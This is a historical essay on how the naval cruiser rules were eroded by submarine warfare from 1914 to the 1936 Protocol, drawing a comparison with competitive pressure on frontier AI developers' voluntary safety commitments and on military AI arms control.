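# How competition and reciprocity erode restraints on a new technology, from submarine cruiser rules to AI safety commitments

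## Cruiser rules, submarines and voluntary AI commitments

Cruiser rules, or prize rules, are the part of the law of naval war that protects people aboard merchant ships. They require a warship to stop and search a merchant ship, and to move its crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. "Cruiser" is used here in its older sense of a warship sent out alone, often to hunt enemy trade. Surface warships could follow the rules without much trouble, but submarines could do so only at great risk. In both world wars, navies ended up using submarines to sink merchant ships without warning or providing for those on board, a practice known as unrestricted submarine warfare.

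The cruiser rules matter outside naval history because they are a well-documented case of rivals abandoning a restraint they had accepted. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also compete with one another and have published restraints of their own. States face a related choice over AI in weapons. How far the comparison holds in either case depends on what the rules required and why submarines made them hard to follow.

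### How the rules worked

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of past attempts to limit weapons, explains that the law allowed a warship to fire on an enemy warship without warning, but required it to give a merchant ship a warning and a chance to surrender. Much of naval warfare aimed to cut off the enemy's supplies. The law allowed attacks on those supplies but treated the sailors who carried them as noncombatants.

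The warship first signalled the merchant ship to stop, firing a warning shot if necessary. An officer then crossed by boat to check which country the ship belonged to and whether it carried contraband, meaning goods that would help the enemy's war effort. He examined the ship's papers and, if they left doubt, its cargo. A neutral ship without contraband went on its way. An enemy ship, or one carrying contraband, could become a "prize". Sailors from the warship, called the prize crew, took it into port, where a prize court decided whether the capture was justified.

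The cruiser rules allowed a warship to sink a merchant vessel only as an exception, and required it to protect the people aboard. A 1936 protocol gives the most exact wording of this duty. Its signatories described its contents as established law and applied it expressly to submarines. *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II* (Mallison and Mallison) reproduces the text. A warship may not sink a merchant vessel, or leave it unable to navigate, until it has put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a "place of safety". The ship's own lifeboats count only if the people in them are safe in the existing sea and weather, because land is near or another vessel is there to take them aboard. The protection lapses if the merchant ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists the search.

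A surface cruiser gave up little by obeying the cruiser rules. It was usually far better armed than the merchant ships it hunted, so it lost little but time by giving a warning. It had sailors to spare for a prize crew and room for prisoners. The captors could even profit, since a prize court might award them the value of what they brought in.

### Why submarines fitted the rules badly

Submarines were extremely vulnerable on the surface, and Scharre and Lamberth observe that giving a warning took away their only advantage, surprise. They also had no space aboard for the crew of a sunken ship.

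In a memorandum of January 1914, Admiral Lord Fisher considered what a submarine could do after finding a merchant ship. Fisher had run the Royal Navy as First Sea Lord from 1904 to 1910, and he later printed the memorandum in his book *Records* (1919). He reasoned that the submarine could not capture the ship, because it had no spare men for a prize crew. It could not escort the ship into harbour either, and it would gain little by wrecking the engines or propeller. It could therefore only sink the ship or let it go.

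Fisher also considered whether the law might oblige a submarine to fire a warning gun, and thought the idea useless. Modern submarines could catch most merchant ships because they were faster on the surface, but a submarine had no prize crew to send across, so it would still have to sink the ship it had stopped. If that ship turned out to be armed, the warning would have exposed the submarine for nothing. Identifying ships was also difficult, since flags look much alike through a periscope against the light, and an apparent merchant ship might be laying mines or carrying troops.

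Submarines could obey the cruiser rules at least some of the time. Scharre and Lamberth call the maritime rules drafted before the war "essentially impossible" for submarines to comply with, but their own account of 1914 suggests a weaker claim. In the few cases where German submarines attacked merchant vessels early in the war, they fired a warning shot, searched for contraband and saw to the crew's safety before sinking the ship. This was slow and dangerous, and it grew more dangerous as more merchant ships carried guns. The difference matters for any comparison with other technologies, because competition can only erode a rule that someone is able to follow, even if following it puts them at a disadvantage.

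### What people foresaw before 1914

Governments had an early chance to avoid the problem. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, Russia proposed banning submarines from naval battles. The delegates disagreed about whether submarines were useful. Many expected their short range to limit them to coastal defence, where they would mainly help small countries that could not afford large fleets, and the conference voted the ban down. The proposal concerned fighting between navies, so it would have protected merchant ships only as a by-product.

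When governments met again in 1907 to codify the law of maritime war, they agreed provisions on hospital ships, merchant ships and prisoners, but none that mentioned submarines. Nor did the Declaration of London of 1909, which never came into force. Scharre and Lamberth found only one passing reference in 1907 to the earlier proposal to ban submarines. The Belgian delegate recalled that most of the powers had seemed ready to accept a ban in 1899 if everyone did, but he no longer saw any sign of such an idea. He may have overstated the earlier support, given how divided the delegates had been, but the condition he described matters because it made each power's restraint depend on that of all the others.

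So the old rules stayed in place and applied to submarines by default. Few naval officers seem to have worried about whether the rules suited them. An essay published by the Naval Submarine League, an American association, describes the pre-war consensus that raiders would stop merchant ships, search them, and send the crew to the lifeboats before destroying a captured ship.

Fisher was the exception, though he reached this conclusion late. In 1918 a correspondent credited him with predicting in 1912 that submarines would transform naval warfare, and Fisher replied that he had been saying so since 1904. His papers of 1903 and 1904 support this, but they are about battleships and troop transports. He turned to trade in a memorandum of January 1914 and drew the conclusion that others avoided, that a submarine used against commerce at all "must sink her captures", however barbarous that might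 appear. "The essence of war is violence," he wrote, "and moderation in war is imbecility." He could suggest no way of meeting the submarine threat except reprisals.

Few people read the memorandum. In March 1918 Bonar Law, answering for the government in the House of Commons, said that Fisher had given it personally to the Prime Minister and to the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy. According to Hansard (1918), the record of parliamentary debates, it never went to the Board of Admiralty or the Committee of Imperial Defence, and Bonar Law thought the Cabinet had not seen it either. The catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge says it was presented to the Prime Minister in February 1914. Some version may have circulated among senior officers slightly earlier, since the Centre also holds a minute of 25 December 1913 from the First Lord to three of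 the Sea Lords, the navy's professional chiefs, about a paper by Fisher on submarines.

Winston Churchill, the First Lord, did not accept the argument. He regarded the sinking of merchant vessels by submarines as the greatest question about the next war, but could not believe that it would "ever be done by a civilized power". The Naval Submarine League dates these words to 1913. Churchill was meanwhile putting guns on British merchant ships. He assured Parliament that the guns were for defence against armed enemy merchantmen, not warships, and that the ships would remain noncombatants. Fisher thought the policy unfortunate because it gave a hostile submarine "an excellent excuse" to sink such ships, namely self-defence.

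Hurd (1921), in *History of the Great War*, the British official account of the merchant navy, claims that hardly any naval officer of any nationality had seriously contemplated such attacks before the war. This goes further than the evidence allows, since Fisher plainly had. Hurd is more persuasive on German intentions, because Germany had only twenty-eight completed submarines in the summer of 1914, far too few for a navy that planned to cut off British trade with them. The Naval Submarine League's essay supports this reading, reporting that Germany had about twenty boats available when the first campaign against shipping opened in 1915, a tenth of what a staff study had said the task required. Germany does not appear to have entered the war with a plan to break the cruiser rules; it decided to do so later, under pressure.

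### Three ways a restraint gives way

Three mechanisms that erode restraints recur in the history of the submarine. The simplest is the necessity claim, the argument that a party may break a rule because keeping it would mean defeat or an unacceptable loss. A party can make this claim and still accept that the rule exists and is a good one.

Reciprocity means keeping a restraint only as long as the rival does, so it can preserve a rule or end it. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in the heat of war, fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armed forces. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act of war, defended as a response to the enemy's earlier breach and meant to make the enemy stop. But the enemy seldom agrees that it broke the rule first, so it treats the reprisal as a new breach that warrants a reprisal in return.

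Post hoc tolerance means leaving a breach unpunished, whether or not the rule is formally kept. The best-known naval case is Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal held that he had violated the 1936 protocol. Mallison and Mallison report that it did not base his sentence on that finding, because the United States had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific.

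An invented example shows how the mechanisms can reinforce one another. Two farms share a pond and agree not to pump from it at night, when the water level recovers. In a dry August the first farmer pumps at night anyway and claims necessity, saying that the seedlings will otherwise die. The second farmer sees the level drop and invokes reciprocity, pumping at night in reprisal and promising to stop as soon as the first does. The first farmer now has a second reason to continue, since the neighbour is also emptying the pond. When the rain comes in October, the landlord confirms that night pumping is forbidden, notes that both farmers did it, and fines neither. After this post hoc tolerance, the agreement is still in force the following August, but both farmers know that breaking it brought no fine.

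In principle, each mechanism should produce different evidence. If necessity drove the first farmer, the pumping would have started in a dry year whatever the neighbour did. If reciprocity drove the second, that farmer's pumping should begin after the first farmer's breach and end when the first farmer stops. If tolerance played a part, pumping should start sooner and with less excuse a year later. Real records are harder to interpret, because a government that wants to break a rule for its own reasons has an incentive to say that the enemy broke it first.

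A rival explanation is that the rule was a poor one for the technology. Scharre and Lamberth lean towards this view, arguing that arms control lasts only where states can comply with it, and that restraint on submarines gave way once war revealed the practical difficulties. In the pond example, perhaps nobody could have farmed that land without water at night. If so, the farmers' excuses and quarrels were part of how the agreement ended but not the reason it ended, and a better-designed agreement might have survived the same quarrels.

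### Voluntary commitments by AI developers

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it then applies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one. These frameworks typically contain if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards, or to pause, if a model reaches a stated level of capability. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show a model giving real help to a novice who wants to build a biological weapon, it will not release the model until specified protections against theft and misuse are working. A framework may also include a competitor clause, which makes the developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. These are company policies, and developers have since rewritten parts of them.

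Voluntary AI commitments can reasonably be compared with a rule of war because the parties are in similar positions. Under either restraint, a competitor is expected to accept delay or lose an advantage for the sake of people outside the contest, and a party that complies alone bears the disadvantage alone. A competitor clause makes reciprocity an explicit term of the commitment. A developer that defended a weaker safeguard by saying it could not otherwise keep competing would be making something close to a claim of necessity.

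The comparison needs testing because the two cases differ in large ways. The cruiser rules were law between states, and a state at war could not cancel them by announcement. An AI developer writes its own framework and can amend it, so it can lower a safeguard without breaking a commitment. Outsiders may never learn that a developer skipped a test, whereas a torpedoed ship usually leaves witnesses. Losing customers to a rival is also less harmful than losing a war, so a developer should find it harder to plead necessity. And it is far from clear that safeguards take away a developer's main advantage the way a warning shot took away a submarine's.

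The comparison is more direct for states. Scharre and Lamberth compiled their history of submarines, poison gas and other weapons to judge the prospects for arms control in military AI. They conclude that a ban on all military uses is probably infeasible, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian applications, but that limits on particular uses may be possible. They also warn that being open enough to reassure a rival about compliance may expose one's own weaknesses, an obstacle that companies face too.

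## The First World War record

### From the *Glitra* to the war zone

On 20 October 1914 the German submarine U-17 stopped the British steamer *Glitra* off Norway, gave her crew time to board the lifeboats, sank her, and towed the boats part of the way to the coast. She was the first merchant ship sunk by a submarine, and her crew survived. Six days later another German submarine torpedoed the French steamer *Amiral Ganteaume*, which was carrying about two thousand refugees, in the Channel without warning. Spring Rice cited this attack in a February 1915 memorandum, *The British Ambassador (Spring Rice) to the Secretary of State*, as proof that Germany had taken up the new method early in the war. Germany did comply with the cruiser rules in 1914, but there were exceptions from the first month of submarine attacks on merchant ships.

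Submarines were still a minor danger to trade. The Admiralty counted 88 British merchant ships sunk or captured up to 10 March 1915, according to figures from the *New York Times* on the website Old Magazine Articles. Surface cruisers accounted for 54, submarines for 22 and mines for 12.

In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, where ships that left its prescribed routes would be in danger from mines and warships. It presented this as a response to Germany, which had been laying mines on the high seas since the start of the war. The measure also gave Britain a firmer hold on neutral trade. In a telegram of February 1915, *The Ambassador in Germany (Gerard) to the Secretary of State*, Gerard expected Berlin to complain that American ships had to take an English pilot and submit to search even when bound for Holland.

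Germany replied with a zone of its own. In *Alfred von Tirpitz on German Declaration of Naval Blockade of Britain*, an extract from his memoirs, the navy minister Tirpitz (1919) wrote that Admiral von Pohl and the Chancellor decided on it in a conference on the evening of 2 February 1915. Two days later the German Admiralty (1915) declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. It said that from 18 February it would destroy every enemy merchant ship found there, and that it could not always avoid endangering crews and passengers. Neutral ships would also be at risk, it said, because the British government had ordered its own ships to use neutral flags.

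The American government protested, and the German foreign minister replied in a note on 16 February. Germany pleaded necessity, saying that it acted "only under the strongest compulsion of national self-preservation". It also claimed a right of reprisal, arguing that Britain was trying to starve a civilian population and that the submarine campaign would force Britain to return to fighting within the law. Finally, it said that neutral states had put up with the British measures, tacitly or under protest, and that it relied on them to show "not less tolerance" towards German measures.

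### The American proposal for mutual restraint

The German note ended by saying that if the United States could get Britain to observe the Declaration of London, the unratified code of 1909, and so let food and industrial raw materials through, Germany would "gladly draw the necessary conclusions". For a few days a deal seemed possible. Page, in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*, reported on a lunch with the Prime Minister, the Foreign Secretary Sir Edward Grey, and Edward House, President Wilson's confidential adviser. He wrote that Britain might offer to keep food off its list of absolute contraband if Germany laid no more mines and sent no more submarines against merchant ships, but warned that this was not certain. The Secretary of State, William Jennings Bryan, still saw a "ray of hope" in it and sketched a bargain for Wilson in a letter that the U.S.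 State Department published as *The Secretary of State to President Wilson*.

On 20 February Bryan sent the same note to London and Berlin. The Morning Oregonian printed it with both replies in *Blockade Limited to European Seas* (1915). Bryan proposed that each side give up floating mines and anchor mines only for defence, within cannon range of harbours. Neither would use submarines against merchant ships except to enforce the right of visit and search, and neither would let its merchant ships disguise themselves with neutral flags. Britain would let food into Germany, where American agents would make sure it reached only civilians. Bryan offered these terms as a matter of expediency, leaving everyone's legal claims unchanged.

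Germany accepted most of Bryan's proposal on 1 March, with conditions. It wanted to keep anchored mines for offensive use, and it asked for fodder and raw materials as well as food. It would confine submarines to visit and search if British merchant ships gave up both neutral flags and guns. Bryan had not mentioned guns. Britain refused on 13 March. Grey wrote that he did not understand from the German reply that Germany was prepared "to abandon the practice of sinking British merchant vessels by submarines".

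The Morning Oregonian reported that American officials were puzzled, because Germany had accepted the submarine clause almost word for word. They could only suppose that a garbled newspaper report had misled London. But Grey's sentence can be read more literally. Germany had promised that a submarine which found an enemy ship or contraband would "proceed in accordance with the general rules of international law", and on the German view those rules allowed it to sink the ship once the crew was safe. Elsewhere in the memorandum that Page forwarded, Grey complained that German submarines had turned the stopping and sinking of merchant ships from an exception into a general practice. Germany was offering to stop sinking merchant ships without warning, but Britain wanted it to stop using submarines to sink them at all.

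The terms also favoured Germany, which would have to restrain only its twenty or so submarines in return for relief from a blockade that was hurting it badly. The Spectator (1915) put the British view bluntly, that Germany would behave if Britain "surrenders the advantages of her naval supremacy". By the time Grey replied, Britain and France had answered the war zone by announcing that they would stop all supplies to or from Germany. House tried again in May, without success. A telegram, *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State* (Page and House, 1915), urged Berlin to offer an end to submarine attacks on merchant ships, and to poison gas, in return for food.

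### The *Lusitania*, the *Arabic* and the *Sussex*

On 7 May 1915 the submarine U-20 torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania* without warning off Ireland. Nearly 1,200 people died, 128 of them Americans. Germany answered that the ship had carried munitions and that British captains had orders to ram submarines. In its protest of 13 May, the United States argued that submarines could not attack commerce at all without disregarding "rules of fairness, reason, justice and humanity". *Defensively-Armed Merchant Ships and Submarine Warfare* (Higgins, 1917), a British lawyer's defence of Allied policy, quotes these words with approval.

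In August a submarine sank another British liner, the *Arabic*, again killing Americans. Germany then gave way and promised that submarines would not sink liners without warning and without providing for the safety of those aboard, so long as the liners did not try to escape or resist. This promise, dated 1 September and enlarged on 5 October, became known as the *Arabic* pledge.

The next crisis began on 24 March 1916, when a submarine torpedoed the French Channel steamer *Sussex* and killed about fifty people. The U.S. State Department's *Neutral rights*, a calendar of the diplomatic papers for 1916, gives the dates of the exchange that followed. On 18 April the United States threatened to break off relations unless Germany abandoned its current methods. On 4 May Germany promised to observe visit and search for merchant ships generally, and to provide for the people aboard any ship it destroyed,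 on the condition that the United States now make Britain obey the law as well. On 8 May the Americans accepted the promise and declared that they regarded it as unconditional.

Britain made no concession before either pledge. The blockade tightened through 1915 and 1916, and on 7 July 1916 Britain and France withdrew what recognition they still gave to the Declaration of London. Yet Germany promised more restraint over these months, each time after an American threat. If German restraint had depended on British conduct, it should have weakened.

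### Guns for defence

In August 1914 the British ambassador assured Washington that British merchant ships carried guns only for defence and would never fire unless an enemy fired first. Ministers maintained this position in public. In a written answer in July 1915, Lord Robert Cecil based the right to carry a gun in self-defence on "the established and uninterrupted usage of the sea" (Hansard, 1915).

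The Admiralty asked for more than that in its confidential orders. On 10 February 1915, six days after the German declaration, it told masters never to surrender tamely to a submarine. If one surfaced close ahead with obvious hostile intent, they were to steer straight at it at full speed. Later that month it told armed ships to open fire on a pursuing submarine that clearly meant harm, even if it had not yet fired.

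The Admiralty explained its reasoning in the revised instructions of October 1915, which Higgins prints. Hostile submarines had often attacked without warning, so a merchant ship's master could not safely let one come within torpedo range. British and Allied submarines had orders to stay away from merchant ships. A master could therefore presume that any submarine that deliberately approached or pursued him was hostile, and could fire first to keep it at a distance.

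This was sensible advice to a captain who could not tell whether a submarine was coming to inspect his papers or to kill him. But it also undermined the cruiser rules from the British side. A submarine has to approach a ship to visit and search it, so a German commander who tried to obey the law was doing exactly what British captains had orders to shoot at. Higgins defended the policy by analogy with assault in English law, where a person who sees a blow coming need not wait for it to land. The analogy justifies the individual captain's response, but the policy still contradicted the assurance of August 1914 that he would wait.

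The Germans treated resistance as a crime. In 1916 they captured Charles Fryatt, master of the steamer *Brussels*, and shot him as an unlawful combatant for trying to ram a submarine in March 1915. British decoy vessels, called Q-ships, made inspection even more dangerous. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026), a reader of German documents and memoirs, describes how these armed ships posed as unarmed neutrals until a submarine came close, then ran up the British flag and opened fire from hidden guns.

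In January 1916 Robert Lansing, who had succeeded Bryan, proposed on behalf of the American government that submarines should obey the cruiser rules and that merchant ships should carry no guns. The Spectator (1916) reported that under these terms a submarine could not attack a merchant ship without warning, the ship had to stop promptly when ordered, and the submarine could fire only if the ship tried to resist. The Americans warned that they might treat armed merchant ships in American ports as warships if the Allies refused.

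Grey was appalled by Lansing's proposal. Page had seen him so grave only once before, in August 1914, when Grey told him of the ultimatum to Germany. Grey called the proposal "wholly in favor of the Germans theoretically and practically", and he had reason to. It would have made compliance much safer for submarines, but no more certain. Germany had broken such undertakings before, and an unarmed merchant ship would be defenceless against any submarine that broke its side of the agreement.

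Gerard reported at the end of January that a German memorandum cited the American note in support of treating armed merchant ships as warships. In February the German government announced that it would do so from the end of the month. According to the newspaper report *Unarmed Ships Safe from Attack*, it insisted that its earlier assurances still stood. It later said that those assurances had never covered armed ships.

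The Allies formally rejected Lansing's proposal on 23 March, and two days later the United States reversed itself. Its new memorandum, which Higgins reproduces, required a submarine to presume that an armed merchant ship was peaceful unless it had conclusive evidence of an aggressive purpose. The memorandum made an exception for ships under government orders to attack enemy naval vessels "in all circumstances", where the crews stood to gain prize money or suffer a penalty. The exception probably did not cover most British ships, because their masters had discretion and instructions to avoid action where possible. But a submarine commander who saw a gun through his periscope could not tell what orders the ship was under.

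### The Holtzendorff memorandum and the decision of January 1917

The German navy asked for an unrestricted submarine campaign well before the winter when it got one. Admiral Scheer's memoirs (War Times Journal edition) give the forecast for 1916, which was that submarines would sink 480,000 tons of shipping a month around England and 125,000 in the Mediterranean, and mines another 26,640, for a total of nearly 3.8 million tons in half a year. Karl Helfferich, then head of the German treasury, wrote in a secret paper of 26 February 1916 that the navy had not proved its assumption and that the campaign would probably bring America into the war (The Spectator, 1917). The government decided against the campaign in March.

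Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, again argued for unrestricted submarine warfare in a memorandum of 22 December 1916 (German History in Documents and Images, 1916). He assumed that unrestricted submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month and that the shock would frighten off at least two fifths of neutral traffic. He expected shipping to and from England to fall by about 39 per cent within five months, forcing England to ask for peace. *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, a journal article on the campaign, describes this as success guaranteed by slide-rule calculation.

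Holtzendorff also ruled out a compromise. The five-month forecast did not apply to the "limited U-boat war on commerce" then under way, "even if all armed vessels were to be considered as open to attack", in the translation published by the Naval History and Heritage Command. Germany had complained for two years that guns on merchant ships made lawful submarine warfare impossible. Holtzendorff, its chief naval planner, now wanted to sink unarmed ships too, and his calculation depended partly on neutral crews fearing attack without warning.

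The Kaiser and his advisers agreed to unrestricted submarine warfare on 9 January 1917. They were under pressure, Gay writes, because Germany's enemies had more people and resources, the blockade was limiting food and war materials, and the army was running out of better options. Helfferich, by then Vice-Chancellor, opposed the decision and considered resigning. Many supporters thought American entry into the war would hardly matter if Britain collapsed first.

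Germany notified Washington of its unrestricted submarine campaign in a note dated 31 January 1917, one day before the campaign began (German government, *Germany's Policy of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, 1917). In 1915 it had offered two weeks' notice as proof of good will. The United States broke off relations on 3 February and then armed its own merchant ships. Daniels issued the orders for their naval gun crews on 13 March (*Regulations Concerning Armed Guards*, 1917), and the United States declared war on 6 April.

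### Could submarines have kept the rules?

For much the same reasons as Fisher, Higgins held that a submarine attacking commerce "cannot comply" with the law, and concluded that nobody should use submarines against merchant ships. In its reply of 1 March 1915, Germany claimed only that guns and resistance on merchant ships would make lawful action impossible, which implied that submarines could act lawfully if the ships were unarmed. In November 1916 Arthur Zimmermann, soon to be foreign minister, told an American newspaper that submarines were strictly complying with the German prize regulations.

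The counts of sinkings, including those Higgins himself supplies, support Zimmermann more than Higgins. In March 1916 the Admiralty published a list of 40 British and 14 neutral ships that submarines had torpedoed without warning in 1915. Post-war British returns record 227 British merchant ships lost to submarines that year. By those figures, more than four in five of the British ships lost were not on the list. Higgins cites a *New York Times* figure of 33 ships sunk without warning, with the loss of 140 lives, between May and November 1916, after the *Sussex* pledge. Submarines sank several hundred ships in total during those months.

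These shares are too favourable to Germany, though it is hard to say by how much. The Admiralty left out sinkings where it suspected a torpedo without warning but had no survivors to prove it, and the most lethal attacks were the most likely to leave none. A warning was also only part of the duty. After sinking ships it had warned, Germany left many crews in open boats far from land, which is not a place of safety on any strict reading. The figures are therefore good evidence that submarines could stop and warn ships in large numbers, but much weaker evidence that they could look after the people aboard.

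How well submarines could operate under the cruiser rules depended heavily on conditions. In the Mediterranean, where submarines sank an average of 125,000 tons a month in the second half of 1915, Lothar von Arnauld de la Perière of U-35 became the most successful submarine commander of the war while mostly stopping ships and sinking them with his deck gun. On a single cruise in the summer of 1916 he sank 54 vessels, many of them small, and used only four torpedoes. Around Britain there were more patrols and decoys. In late April 1916, after the American threat over the *Sussex*, Scheer, who commanded the German battle fleet, was ordered to follow the cruiser rules. He recalled the fleet's submarines from the trade war because he thought it useless to send them out on those terms. They went back in the autumn, still under restrictions, and total sinkings by submarine rose to more than 300,000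 tons a month.

That is the fairest baseline for judging what Germany gained in February 1917. Sinkings roughly doubled within weeks and passed 800,000 tons in April. For several months, as Gay notes, the submarines met or exceeded the German navy's forecast. Britain still held out. It put merchant ships into escorted convoys over the Royal Navy's objections, and the rate of sinkings fell.

Germany lost a little over twenty submarines in 1916, about twenty in the first half of 1917, and more than forty in the second half. Abandoning the cruiser rules did not reduce losses, even at the start, but it greatly increased what each boat sank before the enemy caught it, until convoys took that advantage away. The comparison is not clean, because Germany also had more submarines at sea in 1917 and Britain had better mines and depth charges. But if surfacing to give a warning had been close to suicidal,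 Germany should have lost far more submarines in 1916. Q-ships, the special danger to submarines that obeyed the rules, sank only about a dozen in the war.

The cruiser rules were workable in 1916 in the limited sense that a submarine could keep the main part of them, at some risk, and still do serious damage to trade. But by the end of that year the German navy was judging the rules by whether submarines could win the war in five months while keeping them, and they could not.

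### Who broke the law first

Germany argued that it had "scrupulously observed" the law of naval war up to February 1915, even to its military disadvantage, while Britain had abandoned it. It had considerable evidence for this complaint. Britain had refused to be bound by the Declaration of London, which Germany had adopted as the basis of its own prize law, and was stopping food meant for civilians. The British had brought the American ship *Wilhelmina* into port, for example, although Germany had expressly reserved her cargo for its civil population. On 28 December 1914 the United States had also protested against British interference with neutral trade, and the Germans cited that protest as an apt statement of their grievance.

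Britain replied mainly that Germany had acted first. Spring Rice pointed out that German submarines had torpedoed two British merchant ships without notice on 30 January and fired at a hospital ship on 1 February, before the *Wilhelmina* reached Falmouth on 9 February. Grey added that Germany had laid mines on the high seas from the outset, many weeks before Britain laid any. On food, he cited German authorities. Bismarck had said in 1885 that treating rice as contraband was a justifiable way to shorten a war, and Chancellor Caprivi had told the Reichstag in 1892 that a nation might be justified in stopping an enemy's food imports. On guns and orders to resist, Page reported Grey's view that any new British measures were a consequence of the German announcement and could not justify it.

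On submarines, the British have the stronger argument. The German attacks of October and January came before Germany declared the war zone, and they contradict its claim to have acted "scrupulously". The British order to ram came after the declaration. But Britain can use these dates to rebut only the parts of the German case that depend on the *Wilhelmina* and on the guns. The North Sea military area and the interference with food for Germany were older than the war zone. Grey defended the food policy under the law of blockade, although Britain did not announce its blockade until March 1915. He then described the blockade as a "natural and necessary consequence" of German methods. By the spring of 1915, each government was defending its most damaging policy as a response to the other's crimes.

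The two policies also differed in kind. Grey claimed that Britain would achieve the same aim as Germany "without sacrificing neutral ships or non-combatant lives". In March 1915 this was largely true at sea, where the British seized neutral cargoes, whose owners could go to a prize court, while German torpedoes killed passengers. The claim became less true on land as the blockade went on and German civilians died of hunger and related diseases. Historians still disagree about how many died and how far the blockade was to blame.

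### Reading motives from the documents

Most of the diplomatic notes were meant to be read in Washington. Both governments needed American trade and feared American hostility, so their notes are good evidence of what they thought a neutral would accept, but much poorer evidence of why they acted. Germany's argument, for example, changed with its policy. It told the Americans in February 1915 that submarines could seldom search ships safely, and in November 1916 that submarines were following the prize regulations.

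Holtzendorff was writing for his own side, and his case for the campaign hardly mentions reprisal. This makes him a better witness to motive, though not a neutral one, because he wanted a decision from a reluctant Chancellor and used precise figures to help persuade him. The memoirs that Gay collects, by contrast, were written by people who knew how the war ended and had reputations to protect. The German parliamentary inquiry of 1919 and 1920 had the government's files as well as testimony. Six of its seven members agreed that Germany had itself prompted and desired President Wilson's peace move of 1916. That weakens the claim that the campaign was necessary, since Germany had at least one other course to try, though the inquiry could not establish that the Allies would have agreed to terms Germany could accept.

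Operational records are harder to shape for an audience, but they don't always show why a submarine attacked without warning. Berlin might have ordered the attack, or the commander might have decided on it himself, and sometimes it was a mistake. Higgins quotes the German foreign minister's admission that the crew of the submarine that attacked the American steamer *Gulflight* saw her flag only at the moment of firing.

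The timing of Germany's decisions is the best evidence available, and it suggests that fear of American entry did more than British behaviour to restrain Germany between the *Lusitania* and the end of 1916. Germany tightened its rules when the United States threatened it, although Britain gave nothing in return, and dropped them once its leaders believed they could win before American troops arrived. Reciprocity had more influence on the methods the two sides used in response to each other, above all as Britain armed merchant ships and ordered them to ram submarines, and Germany torpedoed ships without warning. The documents do not establish whether reciprocity could also have restrained the two sides. The closest thing to a test was Bryan's proposal of February 1915, but Britain declined it, so nobody learned whether Germany would have kept its side once it had more than twenty submarines.

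## Treaties of 1922 to 1936 and the Second World War record

### Washington, 1921 and 1922

At the Washington naval conference after the First World War, Britain proposed abolishing the submarine, which its delegate Lord Lee called "a weapon of murder and piracy". France, Italy and Japan refused. The Americans also wanted to keep their submarines, since their advisory committee thought they might one day save the country's distant possessions. But Mallison and Mallison record that all the delegations deplored how Germany had used its submarines in the war, and they could all sign a rule about how to use them.

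A draft by the American delegate Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, restated the cruiser rules as existing law and added that a submarine unable to capture a merchant ship lawfully had to let it go. Under the draft, any state could try a person who broke these rules as if for piracy, even if they had acted under orders. Root also proposed a new, much broader rule that all nations should agree never to use submarines as "commerce destroyers", because submarines could not in practice attack trade lawfully. He preferred a blanket ban because the public could understand it and because detailed rules left a country at war too much room for temptation.

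Root expected the ban to take effect only once the whole world had accepted it, but Arthur Balfour persuaded the five powers at the conference to bind themselves at once. A U.S. Naval Institute essay traces the negotiation through the minutes and concludes that Britain had obtained "a generous half of the loaf" after failing to get submarines abolished. Balfour had likewise called Root's text a second line of defence.

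The delegates noticed gaps in the text but did not close them. Senator Schanzer of Italy asked for a definition of a merchant ship and asked whether a submarine could attack one that was regularly armed. Root answered that no term in international law was better understood. Hanihara, for Japan, thought that a ship giving military assistance to the enemy was no longer a merchant ship, but nobody settled what counted as assistance. The Naval Institute essay lists a dozen doubtful cases, including ships that carry guns, sail in convoy or help the enemy by radio. The American advisory committee had wanted a ban on arming merchant ships for attack, but the treaty did not include one.

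France never ratified the treaty, so it never took effect. Its terms, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces, required all five powers to ratify it first.

The victors reaffirmed the cruiser rules, despite how badly they had failed in the war, because they blamed Germany for breaking them rather than the rules themselves. Dropping the rules would have meant conceding the German argument that submarines needed a law of their own. Root insisted that the article on existing law only certified what was already law. Restating the rules was also easy, because nobody had to scrap a submarine and each navy could go on reading "merchant ship" in its own way. The minutes are good evidence for the first motive, but the second is an inference from how little the delegates wanted to define.

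### Article 22 and the Protocol of 1936

The same five powers tried again in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Article 22 kept the cruiser rules but dropped the ban on commerce destruction and the piracy clause. In a speech included in the trial transcript published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, Otto Kranzbühler, the naval lawyer who later defended Dönitz, argued that the powers had realised criminal law could not solve the problems of naval warfare. The powers may simply have wanted a text that everyone would ratify. The new article carried no penalty, and according to a 1932 U.S. Naval Institute essay, all the Allies' attempts to punish the Germans responsible for the last campaign had failed.

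Even then, not every signatory ratified the treaty, and most of it was due to expire at the end of 1936, though Article 22 had no time limit. The preamble in the Polish government's *PROCES-VERBAL* gives these reasons for a separate protocol, which the powers signed in London on 6 November 1936 and opened to all other states. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* counts 53 parties, one of which was Germany. The UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* also includes Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia, which had no coast and so gave up nothing by joining.

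The Protocol repeats Article 22 word for word. Submarines, like surface ships, must put a merchant ship's passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety before sinking it, except in cases of "persistent refusal to stop on being duly summoned" or "active resistance to visit or search".

The 1932 essay attacked the exception for ships that refused to stop. Under the older law, it argued, a warship could use force to halt a fleeing ship, but could not sink it with everyone aboard merely for fleeing. A lone submarine had nowhere safe to put a crew, so a captain who saw one surface had every reason to flee, and the treaty now allowed the submarine to torpedo his ship for fleeing. The essay urged governments to delete the whole paragraph in 1936, but they left its wording unchanged.

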